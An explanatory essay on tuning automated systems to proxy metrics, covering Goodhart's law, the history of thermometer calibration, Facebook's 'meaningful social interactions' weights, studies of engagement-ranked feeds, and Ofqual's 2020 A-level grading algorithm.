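# Tuning automated systems to agreed proxies instead of measured outcomes

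## What it means for an automated system to be anchored

Automated systems rank search results, grade essays, score loan applications and heat buildings. Each has quantities that somebody must set, usually by trying different values and keeping the ones that raise a score. The score stands for something people want. For example, a video site uses hours watched to stand for viewer satisfaction, and a school authority uses test marks to stand for good teaching. A higher score may not bring more of what people want, and for many systems nobody collects the information needed to check. Economists, educationalists and computer scientists have written about this problem for half a century, mostly under the name of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

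### The tuning loop

A parameter is an adjustable quantity in a system, such as a weight, a threshold or a coefficient in a neural network. Tuning means changing parameters to raise a score. The system uses its current parameters to produce an output, such as a forecast or a ranked list, and the output is scored. An engineer or an algorithm then changes the parameters in a way that seems likely to improve the score, and the system runs again. This loop may repeat once a year in a committee room or thousands of times an hour in a data centre.

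Machine learning follows the same loop, expressed in algebra. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites a standard textbook definition of training as finding the parameters θ of a neural network that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). A cost is a score where lower is better. The definition includes only θ and J, so the world outside the computer affects training only as far as somebody has built it into J.

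A thermostat can show what can go wrong. Suppose its owner wants the room at 20 degrees Celsius. The thermostat has a temperature sensor and two parameters, the readings at which the heater turns on and off. Every night the software scores the day by how far the reading strayed from 20, then adjusts both parameters slightly. In the first week the heater overshoots and the reading swings between 18 and 22. After a month of tuning, the reading stays very close to 20.

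The room now stays at 18 degrees and never reaches the intended 20, because the sensor reads two degrees high. In the first week, when the control was still clumsy, the temperature swung between 16 and 20, so it was briefly right at the top of each swing.

### Purpose, proxy and error

The purpose of a system is what people want it to achieve, and V stands for its true value in a given case. Here V is the actual temperature of the room. A proxy is the number that takes the place of the purpose when someone tunes or judges the system. Call it M; here it is the sensor's reading. The two are related by

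M = V + error

This equation is close to empty, since "error" is just a name for whatever makes up the difference. It is useful because it directs attention to how the error behaves. In the thermostat, the error is always +2.

We can calculate exactly what the tuning achieved by scoring each week on the average squared distance from 20. In the first week, if the reading spends equal time at every point between 18 and 22, it scores about 1.3. The room scores about 5.3, because the square of the error adds 4. Tuning removes the swings from both, so the reading's score falls to near zero, which is perfect, and the room's falls to 4. Anyone who compared the two during that month would have seen the proxy and the purpose improve together. The room's remaining 4 comes from the error in the reading, which no amount of tuning on M can remove.

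A constant error does no harm in some uses. If the owner carries the same sensor from the bedroom to the kitchen to see which is colder, the two-degree error cancels and the difference between the readings is correct. A biased proxy can likewise rank cases correctly if the bias is the same in every case, but that condition is hard to meet outside thermometry. Thomas and Uminsky list some familiar proxies: clicks for what users like, pupils' test scores for how effective a teacher is, and arrests for crime. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so the error differs from street to street, and a ranking of streets by arrests can be wrong.

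An outcome is what happened in the world, recorded independently of the system and its proxy. For the thermostat, a second, accurate thermometer would provide that record. Independence matters more than the number of instruments, because two sensors from the same faulty batch can agree to a tenth of a degree and both be wrong.

A proxy is easy to mistake for an outcome. Thomas and Uminsky describe how Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for the entries in electronic medical records that best predicted a later stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The model was predicting billing codes. To get the code for a stroke, a patient had to see a doctor, receive the right tests and have someone add the code to the chart, all of which depends on insurance, time off work and the accuracy of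 the diagnosis. The model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care. Its score was good, and it took people who knew something about strokes to notice that the predictors were absurd.

### When outcomes come back, and when they do not

An automated system is anchored if its output is regularly compared with outcomes and the comparison can force a correction. In weather forecasting, for example, if a model predicts 14 degrees for tomorrow and the thermometer shows 11, the forecasters have a three-degree error on record by tomorrow evening, and no change to the model's parameters will alter the reading. A system is unanchored if its only test is an agreed number. An example is a formula that ranks posts in a social media feed by points, where the designers chose how many points a like or a comment is worth. If they tune the formula and check the new version by counting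 points, the points go up, but the check doesn't measure whether the feed achieves its purpose, such as making readers better informed or happier.

A measurement anchors a system only if it can force a correction. An accurate thermometer in a drawer does not anchor a heating system, and neither does one that a tenant reads every morning if only the landlord can change the settings. But an anchor can be very crude. A tenant who shivers and turns the dial up to 22 has compared the output with an outcome and corrected for the sensor's error without knowing about it.

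How much protection an anchor gives depends on how often outcomes arrive and for which cases. If the accurate thermometer is included in the nightly scoring, every cycle has a measured outcome. On the first evening, the software compares the sensor's reading of 20 degrees with the thermometer's 18 and subtracts two degrees from the sensor's readings, so the fault lasts one day.

More often, outcomes arrive late or for only a few cases. Suppose a technician tests three of the thermostats in a block of sixty flats each autumn, and the loops run on M alone for the rest of the year. How useful the visit is depends partly on how quickly the error can change. A sensor that always reads two degrees high needs only one visit, but one whose error grows by half a degree a month will be six degrees off by the next visit. It also depends on whether the three flats resemble the other fifty-seven. Lenders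 face both difficulties, because they learn whether a borrower repaid only years after scoring the application, and they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

For some systems, nobody measures outcomes at all. If the thermostat were in a storeroom that no one enters, and there were no technician, its log would still show 20.0 every night.

An otherwise identical thermostat with an accurate sensor in the storeroom next door would also log 20.0 every night. The two logs would match even though the storeroom was at the right temperature and the first room was two degrees too cold. An unanchored system may be doing exactly what its owners want, but its score would be just as good if it weren't, so a good score isn't evidence either way.

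Confidence then has to come from outside the loop. A proxy can be trusted without an anchor if its error was small when last checked, the error has little cause to change, and the tuning cannot affect it. The sensor might meet these conditions because the manufacturer tested it before selling it, its type is known to hold calibration for years, and moving the switching points has no effect on how it works. Sometimes this kind of reasoning is the only option. As Thomas and Uminsky point out, many of the things people care about cannot be measured, so a missing anchor is not necessarily due to negligence.

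Drift is a widening gap between the proxy's value and how well the system meets its purpose. A sensor that always reads two degrees high has an error but no drift. If its error grows by half a degree a month because the sensor is ageing, that is drift, but it would happen even if nobody tuned anything. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern were concerned with measures that become unreliable because people use them.

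### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and looked for an intermediate target that was easier to manage. Goodhart recalled in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on his own law, that each country naturally chose the measure of the money supply that had until then been most steadily related to nominal incomes, and hence to inflation. Britain had changed its whole approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down.

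An oil shock and a property boom and bust would have damaged some of these relationships anyway, but Goodhart noticed that the damage seemed worst for the measures central banks had picked as targets. The selection itself might explain part of this, because whichever of several relationships fitted the past best will usually fit the next few years less well. Goodhart's law said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law*, he called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He made the remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, traces the law's first appearance to his paper on British monetary management.

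The central banks were at least partly anchored, because statisticians kept publishing figures for incomes and prices regardless of what happened to the money supply. People could tell from those figures that the relationship between the money supply and incomes and prices had broken down.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes such as job training and compensatory schooling, wrote in the 1970s that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, illustrated both effects. Under pressure to raise the rate, officers could put off recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the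 rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed, which undermined justice. Campbell noted that the delayed recording was hard to catch because no independent record of the complaints existed, which means the clearance rate had no anchor in the sense used here.

Who came first is mildly disputed. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell and then Goodhart, working independently. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say only that Campbell arguably came first.

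The version of Goodhart's remark that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the spread of performance audits through British universities. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them. She was following Hoskin (1996), who had already turned Goodhart's remark into the rule that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who traced this history, called Strathern's restatement more succinct and more general.

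Goodhart wrote that a relationship between two quantities will *tend* to collapse. Campbell made the harm a matter of degree and extended it to the work itself. Strathern's version is less precise because it omits both the second quantity and "tend to". Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have stretched Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

Taken literally, Strathern's wording is false of the thermostat. The reading has been a target since the owner switched the heating on, and it is still as good a measure as it was before, with the same error of two degrees too high. This bears on Thomas and Uminsky's argument about AI that training a neural network turns a measure into a target by definition, and so the risks of optimising a number grow. Their premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if the tuning can change the error as well as the score.

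A small change can widen the gap between the thermostat's reading and the room's temperature. Suppose the thermostat's software also controls the room's air vents, and one of them blows warm air across the sensor. Night after night, the tuning favours opening that vent because this holds the reading at 20 more steadily than anything else does. Warm air collects around the sensor, the heater runs less, and the far side of the room cools to 15. The error there grows from two degrees to five while the log still shows 20.0.

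## How a number and its weights are agreed

The thermostat's faults were easy to describe because nobody disputes what 20 degrees Celsius means. Most proxies are open to more dispute. Before anyone can tune a social media feed to a points score, somebody has to decide what earns points and how many, and someone else could reasonably choose differently.

Alain Desrosières, a French statistician and sociologist, held that "to quantify is to invent a convention and then to measure." Diaz-Bone and Didier (2016), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, trace the idea partly to his job at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, which asked him in the 1970s to update the country's roughly thirty-year-old list of occupational categories. Such a list must specify, for instance, whether a baker who owns her shop is a craft worker or a shopkeeper. Nobody can count either group until someone has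 decided, and both totals depend on the decision.

Desrosières held that statistics are both conventional and real. Once a rule settles whether bakers are craft workers, a count of craft workers can be right or wrong. Careful counting makes the count more accurate, but it does not improve the rule.

### Checking a thermometer without a thermometer

Physical measurement starts from conventions too, and the history of the thermometer is the best-studied case of people getting beyond them. Philosophers call the difficulty the problem of coordination: how to link an abstract quantity, such as temperature, to something a person can read off an instrument. A set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lays it out in steps. A physicist wants to know a quantity X, the temperature. She cannot observe X directly, so she observes Y, the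 height of a liquid in a glass tube, and infers X from it. For that she needs a rule,

X = f(Y)

To find f by experiment, she would need matching values of X and Y, but the values of X could only come from a thermometer that already worked.

Suppose a maker fills thermometers with different liquids, marks each one 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between into equal degrees. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that there is no fact of the matter about which liquid expands evenly until somebody chooses a standard liquid.

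Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, had tried to solve this problem in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. The mixture should be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. His mercury thermometer read 38.6, his alcohol thermometer 33.7 and his water thermometer 19.2. Mercury came closest to 40, but the test assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. The chemist John Dalton argued that it does not, and settling the disagreement would have required a thermometer they could already trust.

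In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by assuming only that a real temperature has a single value in a given situation, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another, made from a different glass, read 360.5. Air thermometers agreed much better, staying within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities (Granados Mateo, *How scientists made temperature measurable*).

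Regnault's test can rule out a thermometer but can't prove it accurate, because every instrument of the same type may share the same fault. According to NYU's notes, two types could each be internally consistent and still disagree with each other. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost three degrees lower than the air thermometer at around 320 degrees.

Agreement between instruments that work in different ways is stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current. He had no proof that any of them was accurate so far below zero, but they all gave readings near −40 degrees. A gas, a liquid and a pair of metals are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount,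 so the simplest explanation is that they were responding to the same thing.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from an inherited standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Granados Mateo stresses that there was never a final proof, and that at some point somebody had to judge that the agreement was good enough to proceed. Evidence could still count against that judgement, because the next instrument might have given conflicting readings.

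### What a social index lacks

A score for well-being or teaching quality starts, as thermometry did, with an observable Y and an unknown f, but progress from there is much harder. Regnault could assume that temperature has one value at one place and time. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt doubt that this holds for poverty, social exclusion or the quality of a PhD programme. In their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, such concepts have too many aspects to capture on a single scale, and people need different measures of them for different goals. If so, two poverty indexes may disagree without either being faulty.

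Independent measures are also scarce. Likes, comments and minutes spent on a site all record the same person's behavior there. If all three rise together, the person may be enjoying the site or arguing with someone on it.

Psychologists study this problem as construct validity, which is how accurately a measure represents the abstract attribute, or "construct", it is supposed to assess, such as anxiety or reading ability. *The experimental psychology behind coordination* (Padovani, 2026) treats it as closely related to the coordination problem. Psychologists can test for it by measuring the same attribute with different procedures and checking whether the results agree, an approach that resembles Pouillet's experiment. A neat statistical pattern within one questionnaire shows that its scores are repeatable, but they might measure something else, such as how willing people are to complain.

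The philosopher Anna Alexandrova accepts this kind of testing in principle but objects to how researchers carry it out for happiness and well-being. She argues that they often have no theory of what well-being is and rely on what respondents ordinarily take it to mean, which turns validation into a narrow technical exercise. Comparing a measure with later outcomes is a stricter test, but many social indexes have no outcomes to compare with, so their designers have to choose a measure without it.

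### Whose values should decide

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, calls a choice value-laden if the evidence does not force it and it has morally significant consequences. For example, the carbon emissions from making a shirt can be counted against the country that produced it or the country that bought it. This choice is value-laden because it affects which government people hold responsible. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is not, because nobody is worse off either way.

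Several philosophers think the people affected should settle such choices. Alexandrova pointed to a poll in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked citizens what mattered to them before it chose its measures of well-being. She and Mark Fabian later worked with a British charity whose staff and beneficiaries helped define well-being and pick the questions. Sebastian Rodriguez Duque, Eran Tal and Skye Barbic began a similar project with a Canadian mental health service. Andrew Schroeder prefers to use the values of the democratic public as a whole, because he fears that scientists will lose the public's trust if measures are made to suit particular groups.

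Ohnesorge replies that they all assume a measure can follow the values of whichever group is affected and still work as a measure. For him, a measure works only if equal distances on its scale represent equal differences, so that a rise from 10 to 20 is as large as a rise from 70 to 80, and if its results are stable and agree across instruments. His evidence comes from the study of earthquakes.

Early seismologists graded earthquakes by intensity. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Residents sent in reports, and the scale recorded what they cared about. But the levels were unsuitable for arithmetic, because nobody could say whether the step from level III to level V was as large as a two-level step higher up the scale. The signs could also conflict, since the damage in a town might indicate one level and the seismograph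 another.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a magnitude scale that gave each earthquake one number, based on the largest swing of the seismograph and corrected for distance. Keiiti Aki later replaced magnitude with the seismic moment, which multiplies the area of the fault that slipped by the distance it moved and the rigidity of the rock. Moment is a reasonable approximation of the energy released, and seismologists get consistent values for it across regions and instruments, much as Regnault did with his air thermometers. To get this consistency, they switched from measuring an earthquake's effects on people to measuring what happened underground. Ohnesorge's argument against his opponents is that if a successful measure often has to set aside stakeholders' values, then anyone who insists on those values must often give up on measuring.

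The history is good evidence that the two aims can conflict, since people had studied intensity for about a century without turning it into a proper quantity. But Ohnesorge himself calls the case rare, and a single case supports his claim that the assumption is "at least sometimes" false better than his later claim that it is "frequently" false. Moment is also an excellent measure for understanding faults but a poor proxy for deciding which streets need stronger buildings, because it gives one number for the whole earthquake and the shaking differs from street to street. Ohnesorge concedes that the new scales were of little use for mapping hazards, and he writes that twentieth-century seismology is "surely no model" for how to do it. In this century, seismologists have gone back to collecting residents' reports.

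The other side also has a gap, and Ohnesorge's criticism of it seems right. The charity project shows that staff and beneficiaries can agree on a questionnaire, but not that a ten-point difference means the same at the top of the resulting scale as at the bottom, or that the scores would match another measure of the same people's well-being. Approval by everyone affected gives a number some authority but does not make it accurate.

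Someone designing a score for an automated system probably can't do what the seismologists did, because they could measure a physical event behind the residents' reports. Nobody has found anything comparable behind "good teaching" or "meaningful conversation", so a designer who excludes the users' values will be left with the company's values or her own. Asking the users is better. But Ohnesorge's strictness about scales still applies, because a points system adds unlike things together, which presupposes an exchange rate between them.

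### Facebook's exchange rate

Facebook had to set such rates in a hurry. In late 2017 its users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and the company decided to rank posts in its News Feed by a new score called "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced the change in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, gave its purpose as helping people interact more with those they care about, and said that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to interact with. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a report for CNN Business, describes how the company chose the weights. She drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed. The team had little over a month to decide how much a comment should count against a like, and settled on these values:

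| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

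The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and the team used the answers to adjust the closeness figures. Many said that having a post reshared meant little to them because the conversation that followed was between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a plain reshare still counted five times as much as a like.

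Facebook also used experiments to build the scale. It gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to learn what keeps people posting, but they may not find those exchanges meaningful. Someone might write three posts in an evening because a stranger insulted her. Jenna Burrell, research director at the institute Data & Society, made a related criticism to Metz, saying that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of the posts or comments. The scale could therefore give 30 points each to a warm message from a sister and five angry words from a cousin.

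Changing one weight can change which of two posts scores higher. Suppose post A has 100 likes, and post B has 30 likes and 20 angry reactions. If a like is worth 1 point and an angry reaction is worth w points, A scores 100 and B scores 30 + 20w. B scores higher whenever w is greater than 3.5.

| Weight of an angry reaction | Post A | Post B | Higher in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 130 | B |
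| 3.5 | 100 | 100 | tie |
| 1.5 | 100 | 60 | A |
| 0 | 100 | 30 | A |

The two posts stay the same from row to row. A survey that could only place the value of an angry reaction somewhere between 3 and 4 likes would not settle which post ranks higher. The order also depends on who interacted with each post, not just on w. If B's interactions all came from strangers, and A's likes came from friends whose interactions counted in full, B's score would fall from 130 points to 39 and A would win comfortably.

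No observation can determine w the way a second thermometer can determine the correction for the first. People can measure what happens at each value of w, such as how often users come back or how many say they enjoyed the evening, but they still have to decide which of those results the weight is meant to improve. The same is true of the weights in a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output.

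### What the weights did

The new score did well on the measures Facebook watched most closely. An internal note from November 2019, which Metz quotes, called it "beneficial for most metrics" through 2018. Likes, comments, revenue, time spent reading the feed and the number of daily users all rose. Facebook could check usage every day, and it reacted quickly where these figures fell. In April 2018 it found that the score was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries for a more balanced mix that included more video.

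It was harder to tell whether the interactions were meaningful, and the signs were not encouraging. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was going viral while posts about self-care and animals struggled. His example, first reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in the *Wall Street Journal*, was a post about things that white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or each other. At the launch weights, the post would score 545,000 points before any adjustment for closeness, 480,000 of them from comments, if every comment was long enough to be significant and no share carried any text.

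A Facebook researcher looked into the publisher's complaint that November. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019 another internal note reported that political parties in several European countries blamed the new score for making politics more negative. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative. This is weaker evidence than the researcher's finding, because the parties were explaining their own conduct and had no comparison group.

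In 2017 Facebook began to count each emoji reaction as five likes, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people engaged, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. An employee asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the *Post*'s investigation. Moderators could halve a harmful post's score, but this did not always undo the effect, because a few posts had scores as high as a billion and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

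Facebook first cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then, in the autumn of 2020, to zero. To settle the final value, the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 was "more externally defendable", according to the planning document for the second cut. The choice doesn't change the order in the example above, because B had already lost its lead as the weight fell from 5.

After the change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and that their overall activity did not fall. If that result is right, the extra weight on anger was not increasing engagement as intended, at least by 2020. Outsiders can't check the analysis because they have only the leaked summary.

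Facebook disputes parts of this story. A spokeswoman told Metz that the score was no "sea change", because the company had counted likes, comments and shares before. The *Post*'s dating of the reaction weights to 2017 supports this. She also said that the score was based on extensive internal and external research, that Facebook ran three tests on a subset of users before launch, and that it keeps refining the formula in response to research and feedback. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a later internal study that surveyed users about changes to the score, which gives her last claim some support.

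Facebook chose its numbers with some care. It surveyed more people than most official surveys do, and it eventually changed the weight that was doing harm. Its pre-launch tests were less suited to catching the problem. A trial on a small share of users can show how those users behave, but publishers and political parties have no reason to change their posts for a feed that most of their audience doesn't yet see.

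### Asking users what they want to see

The alternative is to ask people about each post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this on Twitter in February 2023, when its feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. They recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

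The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores ordinarily vary from tweet to tweet. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them. Because the comparison tweets came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, their choice of accounts alone can't explain the difference.

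Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for stated preference across the whole feed but a bad one for politics. Readers also felt a little happier with the algorithm's choices, as well as angrier, which doesn't fit the idea that engagement ranking only makes people miserable.

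Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by their answers, with 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People who worry about division might not call that a success, even though the participants asked for it.

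A stated preference is therefore another proxy, with errors of its own. It records a moment of reflection during a paid survey, just as a reply records a moment of irritation. The two can disagree about political tweets, as mercury and alcohol thermometers do at the halfway mark, but nobody has found an equivalent of Regnault's test for them. The study was also limited because its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and because the re-ranking could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on how hostile people felt towards their political opponents.

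*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) connects the disagreement to the weights. It uses feeds collected in autumn 2024 from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), and compares the values expressed in the posts, such as caring or tradition, with the values each user claimed to hold. On a scale from −1 to 1, the accounts people followed matched their values at 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted matched at −0.15, so it tended to promote values that users said they cared less about. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure turned slightly positive.

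Epstein and colleagues suspect that a heavy weight on replies could lead an algorithm to show people posts they argue with, which would draw more replies and cause it to promote more such posts. People's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, but their replies hardly fitted at all, probably because people often reply to object. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, close to the 30 to 1 that Facebook had chosen for comments. The researchers have not tested the suspected feedback loop experimentally, and their data on what people did with posts cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 users.

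## Calibrating to past results when no exam was held

In the summer of 2020, England had to grade about 275,000 A-level students who had sat no exams. A levels are the subject exams that students in England usually take at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. The government had cancelled the exams that March because of the coronavirus pandemic, and asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, to ensure as far as possible that grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years".

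Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the algorithm Ofqual built in response. The first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Those grades are the purpose, V in the earlier notation, and nobody could observe them. Ofqual acknowledged that some students might think they would have done better, and added, "We will never know." It did know how grades had been distributed in the past, so it calibrated the algorithm to those past distributions.

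Even when exams are held, the exam boards that set and mark A levels use past results to calibrate grades. Every year, they predict how the national year group should do from its earlier exam results. They use this prediction, along with examiners' judgement, to decide how many marks earn an A, so that a hard paper doesn't lower a whole year's grades. The method works because there are scripts to mark, which there weren't in 2020. Students still get their As on the strength of their scripts, and a school that has taught better than before can earn more of them.

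### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

For each pupil in each subject, teachers submitted the grade they judged the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank among classmates. Ofqual trusted the ranks more. Research on earlier years had found that about half of teachers' estimated grades were right, a third too high and a sixth too low. The estimates still correlated fairly strongly with the actual grades, at 0.76 to 0.85, and Ofqual inferred from this that teachers could order their own classes accurately. That doesn't quite follow if the correlations pool pupils from many schools, because differences between strong and weak schools would then account for some of the agreement.

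For most pupils, the algorithm ignored the teachers' grades and predicted a distribution from the school's own record. For each grade it calculated

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who achieved that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years. The next two terms, p for the school's past pupils and q for this year's, are the shares that would be expected to do so based on pupils nationally with the same results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. The difference between p and q measures how much stronger or weaker this year's group is. The last term, r, is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records in whichever group has the lower proportion, and it shrinks the adjustment when records are missing.

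In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils had achieved a B or better. The share predicted from GCSE results was 38.3 per cent for those pupils and 43.7 per cent for this year's, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With r at 0.89, the school's prediction rose to 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or about 47.5 per cent. The school had 35 pupils this year, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking received a B or better.

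In the last step, the algorithm gave each pupil an artificial mark showing how near they were to the next grade, and the boards then set national grade boundaries on these marks so that the totals in each subject came close to the national prediction.

Suppose a class has 20 pupils and a predicted distribution of 10 per cent A*, 30 per cent A, 40 per cent B and 20 per cent C. Before any national adjustment, the grades come out like this:

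| Grade | Predicted share | Number of pupils | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10% | 2 | 1–2 |
| A | 30% | 6 | 3–8 |
| B | 40% | 8 | 9–16 |
| C | 20% | 4 | 17–20 |

The pupil ranked third gets an A, even if her teacher predicted an A* and has a folder of A* essays to support it. Better essays could have helped her only by moving her up to second place, and then the pupil she overtook would have dropped to an A. If all twenty pupils had learned twice as much that year, their ranking could have stayed the same, and then so would their grades. A shift in the national boundaries might raise her to an A*, but that would depend on totals across the country, not on her work. Her GCSE results counted only as one of the twenty records that went into q, and any benefit went to whichever pupil was next to a boundary.

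In *A cutting re-mark*, an analysis for the Royal Statistical Society's magazine, Paulden (2020) pointed out that the algorithm could deny an A* to an outstanding pupil at a school with no history of high grades, even if she had top GCSEs and a confident prediction of an A*. He also described a flaw at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose nobody at a school has failed a subject in three years, but this year's pupils have weaker GCSE results, so the expected share achieving an E or better is 96 per cent, against 99 per cent for past pupils. With complete records, the formula gives 100 + 96 − 99 = 97 per cent, which leaves 3 per cent for a U. In a class of 20, that is six-tenths of a pupil. Ofqual's formula placed the bottom pupil of 20 at the 97.5 per cent point, just past the 97 per cent cut-off, so that pupil would get a U before the national adjustment.

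Paulden's other complaints concern schools whose pupils do unusually well for their GCSE results. In his example, a school's pupils usually average a C when their GCSEs predict a D. This year's pupils have GCSEs that predict a C, so the school could reasonably expect a B average. The algorithm bases the size of the improvement on the national pattern, where pupils mostly move from D to C, although this school's pupils are moving from C to B. The school ends up about a third of a grade below the average it could expect. Paulden has an interest in the matter as a governor of a specialist mathematics school, but anyone can check his arithmetic.

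He also objected that a three-year average puts improving schools at a disadvantage. Ofqual had a better answer to this objection. In an earlier study of GCSE results, only 0.8 per cent of schools and colleges had improved by more than the national average two years running, so projecting a school's recent trend forward would mostly have projected random variation. In tests of the chosen method, predictions were also more accurate with three years of past results than with one.

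### The rule for small classes

No statistical model can say much about a class of four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for the smallest groups. Some accounts describe the thresholds as simple class sizes, but the rule used the harmonic mean of two numbers, this year's entry and the total entry over all the past years in the data:

H = 2 / (1/this year + 1/past years)

If H was below 5, the pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the teachers' grades had no weight. Between 5 and 15, the weight of the teachers' grades fell steadily from one to zero as H rose.

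The harmonic mean, H, stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A school with 8 pupils this year and 24 over the previous three years has an H of 12, although the ordinary average is 16. Its predicted distribution gives 30 per cent weight to the teachers' grades and 70 per cent to the algorithm's. H is always less than twice this year's entry, so a class of two always received its teachers' grades, and a class of seven always had them given some weight. A school with no past results in the subject was treated as having an H of zero and also received its teachers' grades. The class of 20 in the example above, with 60 past pupils, has an H of 30, so its predicted distribution comes entirely from the algorithm.

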